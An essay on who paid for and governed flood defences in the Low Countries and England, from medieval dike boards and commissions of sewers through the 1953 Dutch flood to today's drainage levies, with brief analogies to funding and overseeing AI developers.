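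The two historians also disagree about the Groningen flood of 1717. Van Tielhof mainly blames outdated rules, under which farmers in the coastal villages maintained sea defences that by then protected much of the province. Soens blames the embankment of salt marshes in the seventeenth century, which removed a buffer against storms. Citing the historian Feenstra, Van Tielhof replies that the banks built there then were only low summer dikes, and that people fully embanked the marshes after the floods of 1686 and 1717. If Feenstra's dates are right, the loss of the marshes can't be the main cause.

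### Polders that could not pay

In some polders, the dikes needed more upkeep than the landholders could afford, even if they divided the cost fairly. People called these calamitous polders. The problem was worst in the south-west, where large areas had flooded in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. *From disaster to sustainability* (van Cruyningen, 2014) attributes the flooding mainly to poor maintenance. As investors diked the land in again, the Church and local peasants came to own less of it, and townspeople became the most important owners. These landlords invested in drainage and could organise state support for polders at risk.

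In Flanders, urban landowners had kept dike spending low. The different outcome in Zeeland and its neighbours is further evidence that absentee ownership does not always lead to neglect. Van Cruyningen describes the new owners as more willing to take risks than their predecessors. Their tenants also helped pay for the flood defences, and the state took on part of the risk. Any of these could explain the difference, and he gives the tenants as large a role as the landlords.

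State support did not settle who would pay for flood defence. In *Sharing the Cost of Dike Maintenance in the South-Western Netherlands*, Van Cruyningen (2017) compares calamitous polders in three "states" between 1715 and 1795. He writes that early modern societies found it hard to divide the cost fairly, and that powerful groups used institutions to shift it to poorer ones. He cites Epstein's explanation that political and economic power were not separate in these states. An owner who needed help with a dike might belong to the same circle as the officials who decided on it.

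Sharing the cost of a dike can therefore save it and still be unfair. A shared levy on AI developers to fund independent testing could be unfair in the same way if the largest companies wrote the formula and smaller ones paid more than their share of the risk warranted.

### Rules that outlived their purpose

*Water Management on the Island of IJsselmonde 1000 to 1953* (Mostert, 2012) covers more than nine centuries of water management on a small island near Rotterdam. No fewer than 31 local jurisdictions and about 65 polders managed the island's water, with a few joint arrangements such as shared supervision of dikes. Political scientists call a system with many independent decision-making centres "polycentric", and many recommend it because each centre can adapt its rules to local conditions.

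Mostert found some evidence for these advantages, but also a drawback that the theory had overlooked, which he calls petrification. The island was often slow to adapt, and its arrangements sometimes suited the problems of an earlier period. This resembles drift in the narrow sense of failing to update. The number of jurisdictions may be part of the reason. If a reform needed the consent of all 31, and each independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, it would pass only about one time in five.

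Similar deadlocks were common in the Dutch Republic, the federation of provinces that governed the country until 1795. Van Tielhof thinks the Burgundian and Habsburg officials before it had been better at bringing opponents to a lasting settlement. In 1751 a quarrel between Appeltern and three neighbouring villages over a local cross-dike led to a night-time fight in which a man died. The Republic did settle how the branches of the Rhine would share its water, but pressure from Prussia was decisive.

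In France, by contrast, royal officials stepped in as soon as local owners failed to agree, and the owners lost their independence sooner and more permanently. Intervention could still work well. Morera (2023), in *Water, Politics, and Society*, describes the Bièvre, a small river south of Paris that tanners and dyers had badly polluted. The people along its banks signed an agreement in 1673 but could not sustain it for many years. Conditions improved after the Crown clarified the legal framework, and a royal decree regulated the river in 1732. The Crown spent nothing on the river's upkeep. An outside authority can evidently help without paying for the work, though one with enough power to end a deadlock may also have enough to take over.

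### Did the polders teach democracy?

The Dutch call their twentieth-century practice of consulting organised interest groups on economic policy the "polder model". In 2013 the historians Maarten Prak and Jan Luiten van Zanden traced it back to the Dutch Republic and the medieval communities before it. In the best-known version of this idea, people who had to maintain dikes together learned to debate and compromise, and Dutch democracy grew out of that habit.

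Medieval water management involved many people. In fifteenth-century Holland, landholders debated and voted for heemraden by name, with several candidates to choose from. A voting list from 1459 survives for the polder of Oud-Reijerwaard, south of Rotterdam. The polder's founders had divided it into 42 farms after diking it in again in 1404–05. Most of the farms were about ten hectares and were held by families who had lived there before the flood. Later projects often had farms of 20 to 50 hectares, which suited absentee owners and their tenants but cost far more than the former residents could pay.

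Both Soens and van Tielhof found that participation then narrowed. Boards moved their meetings from the sluice, the mill or the parish church to rooms in town, which suited urban landowners. New rules shut out people with little land. Towns also gained guaranteed seats, and as early as 1323 Utrecht had two of the eleven seats on the board of one river dike. Nearly all the evidence of women helping to run water management dates from before 1550. Some boards eventually replaced their itemised budgets with a general estimate, which the meeting approved every year in the same words.

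Van Tielhof prefers the term "self-government" for even the more open medieval boards, which were not democratic in the modern sense. Landholders believed that those with a stake in the works should run them and should consent to spending in advance. They protested when a ruler appointed a dike reeve who owned no land in the district. Under the same principle, large owners had more say than small ones.

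It is harder to tell whether money itself drove people out. Labour duties gave small farmers a part in the work and a reason to attend the inspection, which a tax bill did not. Yet concentrated landownership could have caused both changes, as it may have done in Flanders. Access to credit may also have mattered. In the eighteenth century, Bunschoten could borrow easily from investors in Holland, and its board gave landholders more opportunities to take part. Mastenbroek, a polder in Overijssel, was short of capital, and its board excluded small landholders from decisions.

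## England's commissions of sewers and drainage boards

In the mid-thirteenth century, people in Romney Marsh, on the south-east coast of England, were quarrelling over who had to maintain the drains and sea defences. The Crown sent a senior judge, Henry de Bathe, to settle the dispute. According to Morgan (2018), in *Funding and Organising Flood Defence in Eastern England, c.1570-1700*, he found a body of jurors already in place, with customs much older than the quarrel. The jurors were 24 local landowners. Bankoff's *Of Time and Timing* reports that a royal charter confirmed the arrangement in 1257. The jurors met as a court, organised the work, set a yearly rate on all land in the marsh and fined people who neglected their duties.

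The Crown later told commissioners in other counties to follow the custom of Romney Marsh. Parliament gave such customs the force of law in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, and a general act of 1532 set out the powers of commissions of sewers across the country. A sewer then meant any drainage channel. The commissions lasted until the Land Drainage Act of 1930 abolished them.

### Amateurs with the powers of a court

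Commissioners were local men of standing with no special training or salary. *Governing flood risk in mid seventeenth-century England* (McDonagh, Worthen and Mottram, 2025) found that 20 of the 23 who sat in the East Riding of Yorkshire in 1646 and 1647 ranked as gentlemen or higher. The commissioners relied on juries of local landholders for knowledge of the ground. A jury inspected a bank or drain, reported what was wrong with it and decided who was liable. The commissioners then ordered the repair or set a rate to pay for it. They could fine people who did not comply, seize and sell their goods and, as a last resort, imprison them.

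The commissions kept working as courts into the eighteenth century, long after Holland's regional boards had become mainly administrative. The English commissions could tax only land that benefited directly from the works or avoided damage because of them, and they needed an act of Parliament to make improvements. The judge Sir Edward Coke found that commissioners in the Isle of Ely had taxed too wide an area. In 1614 commissioners in Northamptonshire jailed William Hetley for not paying, and the Lord Chief Justice censured them for it. So English commissions, unlike the Flemish boards, had an outsider willing to overrule them. But both rulings restrained commissioners who demanded too much, and would not have helped a landholder whose commissioners demanded too little.

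### A year as dikereeve

On the Lincolnshire coast, the commissioners left most of the practical work to local officers called dikereeves, who usually worked in pairs. Morgan studied 260 of their accounts, dating from 1570 to 1700, from 14 coastal parishes and townships. These are just under 14% of the accounts the area originally produced. He could not establish how communities elected dikereeves, but he assumes they were wealthier local men who served for a year, like other parish officers.

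The dikereeves first paid for their "law", the official confirmation that they could collect the rate. The commissioners set the rate in pence per acre, regardless of how productive the land was. The dikereeves used the money to hire labourers, buy materials and inspect the sea defences. They scheduled most big repairs between May and mid-June, when the sea was calmer and workers were easiest to find. Timber was a constant problem because the coast had almost no trees, so they shipped it from Boston or Yorkshire. Both the parish and the court of sewers audited the dikereeves' accounts.

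In a calm year, dikereeves might only have to survey and weed the ditches. North Somercotes spent just under one penny per acre in 1603, whereas Skegness spent nearly 50 pence per acre in 1571 while rebuilding its sea wall. At Mumby Chapel, a storm struck in October 1570 during a building project that cost £844 over four years.

No village could pay for that alone. Around 1500 the commissioners drew up a "Levy Book of the Sea", which listed eleven towns in danger from the sea and 42 "levy towns" that had no sea banks but would flood if the coastal banks failed. The levy towns had to contribute whenever the commissioners thought it necessary. The list stayed in use until the eighteenth century. In 1683 repairs cost nearly £1,000. Landholders on the sea front paid 6 shillings an acre and those in the levy towns paid 1 shilling and 6 pence, on a total of more than 7,700 acres (a pound was 20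 shillings, and a shilling 12 pence). If these rates raised the whole sum, the sea front had about a quarter of the land and paid a little over half the cost.

The levy book settled who would share a large bill, but when a sluice broke in the night, the dikereeve often had to find the cash. In 1694 the dikereeves of Saltfleetby and Saltfleet Haven spent £169, including £74 of their own, mostly on labourers who watched the sluices in shifts day and night and repaired them when they broke. George Hollowe advanced £200 to keep work going on a new sluice at Skidbrook through the winter of 1638–39. He got it back just over a year later, with £18 for his trouble. Trusthorpe kept using one year's rate to pay another's debts, until its dikereeves had to put in £46 of their own in 1691. A parish could therefore be less safe than its neighbour simply because its dikereeve that year was poorer or more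 cautious.

The arrangement broke down completely at Margate, in Kent. In 1642 some residents, mostly those living further from the sea, persuaded the commissioners to give up the rate and let every man defend himself. Smith, the officer in charge of the works, borrowed £200 and spent another £480 to protect the town. The sea still destroyed £4,000 worth of property and more than thirty years of work on the defences.

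Morgan found that dikereeves around Ingoldmells, on the most exposed part of the Lincolnshire coast, spent less than usual in the decades with the most floods. He suspects a vicious circle in which floods made communities poorer, so they repaired their banks badly and flooded again. He also warns that the records are too patchy to show cause and effect.

### The Drypool banks, 1639–1649

Drypool was a hamlet of about 14 households on the Humber estuary, next to the port of Hull. Its landowners had to maintain the banks that kept the tide out of the Holderness Level, a marshy plain stretching more than twenty miles north. McDonagh and colleagues reconstruct what happened when the landowners stopped paying.

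In 1638 the Drypool landowners asked the Privy Council, the king's advisers in London, to make the rest of the Level contribute. They said the banks often cost them the whole yearly value of their land. The council passed the matter back to the local commissioners, who said it would be an "injustice" to burden the Level. In October 1639 the commissioners charged Drypool a double rate of £168. On the same day eleven Drypool men agreed to use the tax money to pursue contributions from their neighbours, and little repair work followed.

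A storm in March 1646 carried away most of the banks' woodwork. A jury estimated repairs at £630 for Drypool and £317 for the neighbouring hamlet of Southcoates, and found that the owners could afford it. By October the commissioners were demanding between £3 6s 8d and £5 an acre in Drypool, for land they valued at £1 an acre, presumably in yearly income. Some residents left, and others moved their goods into Hull, outside the county, where the commissioners could not seize them.

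The commissioners blamed the decay on the residents' wilful neglect. The residents replied that the shore had grown deeper and the tides swifter, and that the Civil War had ruined them. Soldiers from the Hull garrison had burned the timber from the banks, and the town's defenders had deliberately flooded Drypool's meadows to hold off Royalist armies. Both accounts have some merit. Conditions in the Humber were changing quickly at the time. But one landowner, Joseph Blaides, wrote that he had always paid the ordinary rate and objected only when it doubled, which sounds more like a dispute over fairness than an inability to pay.

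That winter the sea broke through the banks in several places and flooded more than twenty townships and parishes. Families lived upstairs and went to market by boat. The water stayed at Stoneferry for six months.

In April 1647 the commissioners gave up trying to get the money from Drypool and ordered 17 townships in the Level to pay 3 shillings an acre. The acreages in their order add up to about 4,100, so the levy should have raised about £615, almost exactly the jury's estimate for Drypool's banks. Spreading the cost cut the charge per acre to less than a twentieth of what Drypool had faced.

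Almost nobody paid the levy. The commissioners promised that it would be charged only this once, and then that Drypool would repay it. They fined the collectors in June for failing to impose it and jailed them in York Castle in July. The collectors pleaded that the hay harvest was at its height, and the commissioners released them once they had apologised and promised to lend their own money for the repairs.

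In the end the commissioners borrowed about £600 on their own bonds and built a new bank, which was mostly finished by late October. That month a jury found that salt water had not damaged the northern townships, and that they would have stayed dry if a drain at Sutton had been in good repair. This gave the commissioners a reason to return to the old rule. They charged Drypool £585 for the new bank, and when the owners again refused to pay, the commissioners seized land and sold it. Joseph Blaides had died by then. The commissioners ordered the sale of his widow Margaret's land towards a debt of £55, and her son bought it.

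The law did not force this outcome. Robert Callis, a lawyer who had served as a commissioner in Lincolnshire, argued in lectures in 1622 that commissioners could charge a whole level if the people normally liable could not cope with a serious danger. He also thought they could charge everyone who benefited from a new bank, since no custom yet determined who should maintain it. On that reading, the bank of 1647 was a good opportunity to share the cost permanently.

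McDonagh and colleagues point out that Lincolnshire had settled in advance how to share such costs and the East Riding had not. One case from the middle of a civil war can't show that a levy book would have saved Drypool, but the commissioners were asking people for money eight years after telling them they owed nothing. An AI oversight body that waited for an incident before asking developers for emergency funds might meet the same resistance, since each developer could argue that it had nothing to do with the failure.

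### From memory to precedent

The people of Drypool argued skilfully from the law, but over time it became harder for people like them to influence a commission. *The Micro-Politics of Water Management in Early Modern England* (Morgan, 2017) traces this change in Gloucestershire and Lincolnshire. Commissions that ran smoothly involved many ordinary people, who valued their right to take part and told the court from memory how the local drains worked and who was responsible for them. Clerks recorded this knowledge in the court's minutes. Commissioners then began to decide cases from the written record, and people without access to it lost influence.

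Written records outlived the witnesses and made decisions more consistent. But a record of how a drain worked in 1600 became less accurate as silt built up and the land sank, and the court no longer needed to ask the people most likely to notice these changes. AI oversight could develop a similar problem if written test procedures came to count for more than the judgement of people who use the models every day.

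### Did London's commissions fail?

Eight commissions of sewers served London in the early nineteenth century. Sunderland (1999), in *'A monument to defective administration'*, examines their work from 1800 to 1847 and concludes that they were efficient, innovative and honest, and that they kept pace with the capital's changing sanitary needs. He argues that the public health reformer Edwin Chadwick was wrong to condemn them, as were the later historians who repeated his criticisms. The commissions built many miles of sewer despite severe legal constraints, and Sunderland credits them with starting the sanitary revolution that historians usually associate with later reformers.

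A commission could do everything its statute allowed and still leave a fast-growing city with poor drains. The fault would then lie partly with Parliament for not updating the law, which would be drift in the narrow sense. Sunderland makes the stronger claim that the commissions did keep up. If he is right, their reputation shows the risk of judging an overseer by what its would-be reformers wrote about it.

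### Who pays for drainage boards now

Elsewhere Parliament had already begun to replace the commissions. From the late eighteenth century it carved nine drainage districts out of the East Riding court's territory, each with its own trustees. The 1930 act then gave the main rivers to new catchment boards and left the smaller channels to internal drainage boards. The Environment Agency, a national body, is now responsible for the main rivers.

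England has 112 of these boards. According to the 2017 report *Internal Drainage Boards* by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, they cover almost 10% of the country, run more than 500 pumping stations and reduce the flood risk to 900,000 homes. Their budgets in 2015–16 ranged from £7,000 to £3.7 million. Farmers pay a drainage rate. For houses, shops and factories, the board charges the local council a "special levy", which the council must pay from its own budget.

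These levies rose from a total of £39.8 million in 2022–23 to £52.4 million in 2025–26, according to the Local Councils' Network's *Cuts to flood protection force councils to step in* (2026). One cause is the price of electricity. A group of four Lincolnshire boards with 53 pumping stations paid £13,000 a year in standing charges in October 2020 and £200,000 three years later. Another cause is that the Environment Agency has cut back its own river maintenance. In Boston, Lincolnshire, the levy was equal to about two thirds of what the council raised in council tax, according to the boards' membership organisation, the Association of Drainage Authorities (ADA, 2026).

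Central government used to fund the special levy. It now gives a much smaller grant to the councils under most pressure. Parallel Parliament's *Internal Drainage Board Levy Support Grant* (2025) reproduces a ministerial statement allocating £5 million to 18 councils, equal to about 40% of the increase in levies since 2022–23. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Internal Drainage Board levy support grant 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists allocations that again total about £5 million, for 17 councils. Rush's *Drainage group marks three years* (2026) reports that a campaign group of 41 authorities was still arguing in October 2026 that having drainage boards puts councils at a disadvantage.

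The boards have a dependable earmarked levy. The councils that pay it can raise council tax only up to a limit, so they have to take the money for a higher drainage bill from other services.

### Seats and audits

A council's number of seats on a board depends on its share of the funding, but council appointees cannot outnumber the elected landowners by more than one. This limit seems to keep some councils from holding more seats. In a 2012 survey that the National Audit Office cites, four of the five largest boards had exactly one more appointed member than elected. Across all boards, 63% of members were elected and 36% appointed.

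Even a one-seat majority would let councils hold the levy down if their members turned up and voted together. But Defra, the environment department, found that a significant number of council members lacked commitment to attending, and it commissioned a study of the reasons. The members who do attend must act in the board's interest and not simply follow their council's wishes. In Bankoff's interviews in the East Riding, most appointed members deferred to the farmers on anything to do with drainage. English councils have the seats and pay a large part of the bill, but they have much less control than the largest payers in late medieval Flanders, who controlled the boards without sitting on them.

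The auditors were more worried about supervision. No government department directly oversees how the boards run themselves, and none can force them to meet a standard of good governance. The Environment Agency can give them directions or take over a district, but prefers to work in partnership. Each board sends Defra a yearly form declaring that it has followed good practice. In 2017 nobody routinely checked these forms against the boards' audited accounts. Most boards had no member with suitable environmental expertise (the report gives the share as almost three quarters in one place and 85% in another), and 60% had given their members no training in the past year. Some boards hire managing agents whose sister companies can bid for the contracts the agents write.

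In practice, ADA did much of the checking. It wrote model rules and persuaded nearly all boards to adopt them, but it has no power over a board that refuses, and the boards are its members. Farming Monthly reported that ADA responded to the audit by saying the boards remained a robust form of local governance. That is hard to accept without better checks, given what happened at the Caldicot and Wentlooge Levels board in Wales. Auditors found in 2012 that the board had weak financial control and had acted unlawfully in some key areas. They investigated because former officers and a former board member complained. The National Audit Office concluded that the English returns, and the little use anyone made of them, would not prevent similar problems. An AI oversight system that relied on developers' own declarations and an industry association would have the same gap.

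### Locked in

Bankoff uses the term "lock-in" to mean that past decisions make any other course too difficult or expensive. His example is the valley of the River Hull, north of Drypool. In the 1760s the engineers John Grundy and John Smeaton planned to drain it as a single system, with a new outlet to the Humber at Marfleet. The scheme was expensive, and the port of Hull wanted the river's full flow to wash silt out of its dock. The outlet did not open until 1832. In the 1860s a drainage authority spent £3,522 on dredging the river, which lowered the water by ten inches. Mill owners then complained of damage, so the authority paid them £2,514 in compensation and spent another £280 to put more than a thousand tons of stone back into the riverbed.

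The boards, like the drains, have changed little. Landowners have one to ten votes each, depending on the value of their land. Elections rarely have more than one candidate per seat, members often serve for decades, and boards usually fill vacancies by invitation. "It's not very democratic but that's how it works," one member told Bankoff. The board dismissed a suggestion to send half of the low-lying land's water straight to the North Sea, although an engineer had proposed much the same in the eighteenth century.

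Bankoff nevertheless thinks lock-in has preserved some valuable things. Farmers who expect to leave their land to their grandchildren have a reason to plan far ahead, and board members often know things about the local drains that the Environment Agency and many councils have forgotten. Mergers could weaken that advantage. The number of boards fell from 172 in 2006 to 112 in 2016, and the auditors favoured more mergers because small boards lack technical support. South Holderness, formed from six smaller boards in 2013, has resisted growing larger for fear of losing its local knowledge.

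## The Dutch water boards since the flood of 1953

The Netherlands has merged its water boards far more thoroughly than England has, reducing their number from about 2,670 in 1953 to 21 today. The old boards could tax the land they protected, and some had centuries of experience, but many dikes in the south-west were too weak for the 1953 storm.

### Small boards with large dikes

Landowners elected most board members and paid the tax. According to Mostert, a limited number of regional boards handled flood protection and major drainage works, and supervised the polder boards in their area. Other boards ran a pumping station or canal for several polders, and about 140 existed only to pay for roads or bridges. In Zeeland, twenty boards looked after the dikes of calamitous polders, which were too poor to maintain their own.

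Many boards had too little land to tax, so they could not hire engineers, and some could not even maintain the works they had. Havekes and van Dam (2022) explain in *Dutch Regional Water Authorities* that the dikes were still small when the boards began. The land then sank, and reclamation narrowed the sea inlets, which made storm water rise higher. Farmers also stopped accepting winter floods on their fields. The dikes therefore had to become bigger and more expensive, but the boards stayed small. Zeeland alone had more than 300, and they had no way to borrow for large works.

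The provinces could merge boards, subject to national approval, and a merger would have spread the cost. But landowners had a serious objection, because the price of land already reflected its tax. Suppose, with invented figures, that land earns 100 per hectare before tax and sells for 20 times its after-tax earnings. Land taxed at 10 sells for 1,800, and land taxed at 40 sells for 1,200. If a merger sets both taxes at 25, all of it sells for 1,500. Owners who paid more for lightly taxed land lose 300 per hectare, and owners of heavily taxed land gain 300 without having done anything. The transfer is largest where the taxes differ most, which is also where the exposed polders most need help.

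Farmers also objected because they expected a larger board to replace their own labour with paid staff and raise the tax. Some board members valued the status of the post, or took the abolition of their board as a criticism.

The water ministry had known since the 1940s that the region's dikes were too low. Officials wrote several reports proposing improvements, but Havekes and van Dam found that the proposals did not get political support.

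### The night of 31 January 1953

The storm broke the dikes in about 150 places, killed 1,836 people, and destroyed or damaged 50,000 houses. Mostert gives the flooded area as 136,000 hectares, while Havekes and van Dam give 175,000.

The dikes were too low, sluices and wooden gates did not close properly, and the warnings failed. The national broadcaster had received messages from Scotland about huge numbers of falling trees, but it went off the air on Saturday night to observe the Sunday rest. The storm warning service sent telegrams and made telephone calls, but some officials were not connected to the system and others were out celebrating. People in the area were used to storm surges and found it hard to tell when one would be dangerous.

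The number and weakness of the boards can't fully explain the flood, though many people blamed them. Members of parliament pointed out at the time that many of the State's own dikes had failed too. The national government had far more money and engineers than any polder, but it had not acted on its own ministry's reports. After the flood, those reports sped up its planning of the Delta Works, a series of dams across the sea inlets of the south-west. If nobody has to respond to an AI evaluation's findings, they could also go unused until an accident.

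### Who paid for stronger dikes

The State took charge of the repairs and paid for them, but only to restore the dikes to their former condition. It also took over supervision of the boards from the provinces. One senator argued for a more lasting change. The old Dutch rule was that whoever suffers from the water must defend himself against it, and since the flood had affected the whole population, he thought the rule now called for national flood protection.

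Mergers also sped up. Zeeland set up boards for whole islands between 1953 and 1965. Small boards objected, but Mostert thinks they lost because the disaster was fresh in people's minds and the boards' most prominent spokesmen worked for large boards or for the provinces. The flood was not the only cause. Most of the decline came later, from about 2,000 boards in 1962 to about 800 in 1974 and 153 in 1988. By then the boards were also taking on sewage treatment, and a small board could not afford a treatment plant.

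Larger boards still needed more money. In 1960 the water board tax often took 30–50% of the rental value of land, and in a few cases more than 100%. The Dutch government was holding land rents down, and many boards taxed buildings lightly.

In 1963 the government proposed to pay 75% of the cost of strengthening sea dikes. If a new dam spared a board from strengthening its dikes, the board would pay the State 25% of what it saved. Parliament and the boards demanded a subsidy of 95% and a contribution of 5%. The boards' national association, the Unie van Waterschappen, also asked the State to cover 30% of the boards' budgets, because their work benefited many people who paid them nothing. A commission of several ministries rejected this in 1967, replying that government bodies often benefit outsiders. It proposed that the State take over the coastal defences instead.

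The cabinet maintained that the owners of protected land should contribute. But it recognised that few boards could afford to, so it dropped the contributions and raised the subsidies to 100%. From 1969 the State also subsidised the upkeep of many flood defences. By then the boards could borrow more cheaply through their own bank, the Waterschapsbank, founded in 1964.

### Pay, say and interest

The Dutch describe the boards' constitution as a unity of "pay, say and interest", meaning that groups with an interest in a board's work should help pay for it and have seats in proportion to their interest. This leaves open how to measure an interest, and whoever controls the board has a stake in the answer.

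In Zuid-Holland, owners of buildings began to contribute around the time of the flood. Paying more than half of the total cost would have entitled them to a majority on the board, so the authorities kept rates in built-up areas low to prevent this. Farmland therefore carried more of the cost, and farmers kept control.

From the late 1960s, politicians argued about whether the water boards should exist. Defenders cited the theory of "functional government", which holds that a public body with one task should represent the groups with a particular stake in that task. Critics replied that this let special interests prevail over the public interest. In 1979 two Social Democrats on an advisory commission objected that the boards' work had become so entwined with the rest of government that any division of seats among interest groups would be arbitrary. They wanted general elections for the whole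 board.

The Water Board Act, in force from 1992, was a compromise. It gave residents seats and required them to pay, alongside landowners, tenants, building owners and businesses. But residents could vote only for individual candidates, and most voters knew neither them nor what a board did. Turnout was usually 20–25%. Candidates at the top of the ballot paper nearly always won, and groups that could organise their supporters, such as farmers, won a disproportionate share of the votes.

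A revision adopted in 2007 introduced party lists for the residents' seats and had organisations representing farmers, nature managers and businesses appoint the members for their reserved seats. Turnout in the first elections under these rules, in 2008, was still under 23%, and only Zeeland exceeded 30%. It rose to 43.7% in 2015, when the government held the elections on the same day as the provincial ones. Many people had apparently stayed away before because a separate vote was too much trouble. Low turnout was therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied, although some scholars had defended it as a sign of "protective democracy", in which people vote to stop abuses and stay at home when they see no big problem.

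### The farmers' seats

Mostert compares what each group paid in 2014 with its share of the seats. The seat shares date from just after the 2015 elections but had been similar since 2008.

| Group | Share of taxes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, including homeowners | 75.7% | 72.4% |
| Owners of agricultural land | 6.0% | 12.4% |
| Owners of nature areas | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Owners and users of commercial buildings | 18.1% | 10.7% |

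Agriculture had twice as many reserved seats as its share of all board taxes would justify. However, nearly half of those taxes were for sewage treatment, which boards charge to polluters and not to land. If all of agriculture's €154 million came from charges on land, it paid about 12% of what the boards raised for water management and roads, and its reserved seats matched that share almost exactly. The same board members also decided on sewage, so agriculture's share of all taxes is relevant too. By either measure, owners of nature areas had far more seats per euro than farmers, and businesses had fewer.

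Farmers also sat in seats meant for other groups. Mostert reports that they held 17–38% of the seats when those are included. When fewer than a quarter of voters turn out, a well-organised minority can win many seats, though winning an election is not capture.

One defence of reserved seats is that a farmer's livelihood depends on the water level in a way that a flat owner's does not. The minister responsible for the boards took this view in the 1970s, arguing that seats should be allocated according to interest more than payment. Van Dam and Havekes, whose 2008 doctoral thesis defended independent boards, add that decisions have wider support when the people affected take part in them. Mostert accepts that there are good reasons for separate boards with their own taxes, but does not think these require reserving 28% of the seats.

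Seat counts show which group could capture a board. Showing that farmers did so would require evidence about decisions, for example that boards with more farmers kept water levels lower than other landholders wanted. Mostert does not test this.

The number of reserved seats has since fallen. As late as 2022, Havekes and van Dam wrote that interest groups appointed seven to nine members of each board. Nieuwe Oogst's *Dit zijn de agrariërs voor landbouwzetels in het waterschap* (2026) reports that in November 2026 LTO Noord, a farmers' organisation, guided the choice of 32 people for the farmland seats on 16 boards. That is two per board, compared with about three in Mostert's figures, and 7–11% of the seats on a board of 18 to 30 members. Owners of unbuilt land, who are mostly farmers, now pay 9.5% of the charges for water management and roads, so their share of reserved seats again roughly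 matches their share of those charges.

### How the boards survived

In 2009, after the banking crisis, the cabinet announced that it wanted to cut €100 million from the water budget. In response, the association offered to have the boards take over part of the cost of strengthening the main flood defences, which the State was paying in full at the time. The boards would also take over the sewers from the municipalities and use the savings to pay for the dikes.

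The municipalities wanted to keep their sewers. The provinces proposed to turn the boards into provincial agencies, which they said would save €300–400 million a year. The association put the saving in administrative costs at only €23 million, and a university research centre it hired estimated €80 million. Before the election of June 2010, most parties wanted to abolish the boards or at least reconsider them. The new coalition kept them and accepted the cuts they had offered, but did not give them the sewers. The offer gave a government short of money a reason to keep the boards, though Mostert's account does not prove that it saved them.

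The next cabinet, in 2012, planned to reduce the boards to 10 or 12 and eventually merge them with five enlarged provinces. There are still 21 boards, so the plan has clearly not been carried out. The Social Democrats had criticised the boards for decades, and their draft programme for 2012 would have put the boards under the provinces, but a party congress voted this down. Since the introduction of party lists, the Social Democrats had become the third-largest party on the boards and held five of the 25 chairs. Party politics had given the boards supporters inside a party that had wanted to change them, although defenders of the boards had feared it would weaken them.

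Expert advisers helped too. The association set up several of the commissions that studied the boards' future. Mostert suspects that even commissions chosen purely for expertise leaned towards the boards, because people usually become experts on water boards by working with them. The commissions' reports mostly supported independent boards and proposed modest changes. One commission, which the association set up in 1997, wrote in its interim report that water management benefits everyone more or less equally, so everyone should pay. In its final report, the commission dropped this idea and went back to dividing the cost among interest groups.

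But experts may also support an institution because it works. In 2004 the cabinet chose small changes over a State takeover, arguing that separate boards lead to water being weighed more consciously against other interests. Mostert traces this argument to a study from 2000, which his references list as commissioned by the provinces' own association. The provinces later wanted to absorb the boards, so the study can't be dismissed as advice the boards had paid for. Critics reasonably replied that firefighting and health care are equally important but have no boards of their own.

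In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a review that the ministry and the boards' association had jointly commissioned. The OECD called the Netherlands a "global reference for water management". It found the water board model justified for flood protection but less suitable for sewage treatment, and noted that Dutch water management over-represented some interests. The minister adopted many of its suggestions but saw no reason to reconsider how the country organised water management. Governments that want advice on AI oversight may also struggle to find experts with no ties to the developers or the evaluators.

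### What the boards cost now

The boards will raise €4.6 billion in 2026, about 1.2% of all Dutch taxes, according to the Unie van Waterschappen's *Waterschapsbelastingen 2026* (2026). They employ 14,000 people and look after 3,200 km of the main flood defences. Each board sets its own rates. A water system charge pays for flood protection and for managing the quantity and quality of surface water, and a treatment charge pays for cleaning sewage. The boards also levy a small charge for discharging waste directly into surface water, and five levy another for roads. Flood defences account for only 12% of running costs, and sewage treatment for 38%.

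In 2026 the boards also changed how they divide the water system charge between owners of buildings, farmland and nature areas. They used to divide it according to the economic value of the property. The new rules take more account of the features of the area and what the board does for each group. Depending on the board, the bill for a typical farm fell by as much as 11% or rose by as much as 40%. The charge may change again. In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, the government announced research into making polluters pay more and giving farmers credit for services to the water system.

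Water board taxes are rising for nearly everyone. In November 2026 the association expected average increases for 2027 of 7% for households and 7.5% for farms and nature managers, according to Nieuwe Oogst's *Boeren en tuinders moeten fors meer afdragen aan waterschap* (2026). A single person in a rented home would pay €228, €15 more than in 2026. These figures come from the boards' proposals. Hart van Nederland's *Waterschapsbelasting opnieuw in de lift* (2026) attributes the rises since 2023 partly to energy prices and climate change. In Flevoland, the Zuiderzeeland board proposed an increase of more than 9%, partly because of ageing pumping stations and weak dikes, according to Omroep Flevoland's *Kosten waterschap stijgen fors, belasting moet opnieuw worden verhoogd* (2026).

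Old works are also the largest cost in the long run. *Opgave en financiën in balans* (Van Wijk, Van der Goes and colleagues, 2025), a study for the boards' association, projects that running costs will be 82% higher in 2050 than in 2029, before inflation. Maintaining and replacing existing works accounts for 51 percentage points of this increase, and new demands such as climate adaptation account for the other 31.

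Replacing a pumping station with a similar one raises costs so much because the boards never bore the full cost of many of their works. The State subsidised some heavily and handed over others for a symbolic sum. Suppose a pumping station cost €10 million, the State paid 75%, and the board spread its own €2.5 million over 40 years. Construction then costs the board €62,500 a year before interest, and nothing after the fortieth year, even if the station is still running. An unsubsidised replacement at the same price costs €250,000 a year. Decades of low taxes can therefore reflect past subsidies and postponed replacement more than efficiency. An AI oversight body that relies on donated computing power and borrowed staff would likewise have a budget well below its real cost.

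On these projections, people would pay the boards 111% more in real terms in 2050 than in 2024. Interest and depreciation would grow from about 20% of running costs in 2025 to about 53% in 2050, which would leave board members much less to decide. The figures after 2029 are rough because they extend three boards' estimates to all 21 and are based on the boards carrying out everything they expect to need.

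### What an earmarked levy can't protect

Redmond (2026), in *Dutch Water Governance*, argues that a separate budget makes the boards more stable because nobody weighs it against defence or education. This is true of the boards' own taxes, but the boards also depend on work that the State pays for, and for that money they have to compete with other State spending.

The State and the boards now share the cost of the national programme to strengthen the main flood defences. The programme ran short of money, and both had to contribute extra. The national budget, as cited in the Unie van Waterschappen's *Analyse Prinsjesdag 2025* (2025), describes the medium-term shortfalls as manageable and the projects starting in 2026 and 2027 as sufficiently funded.

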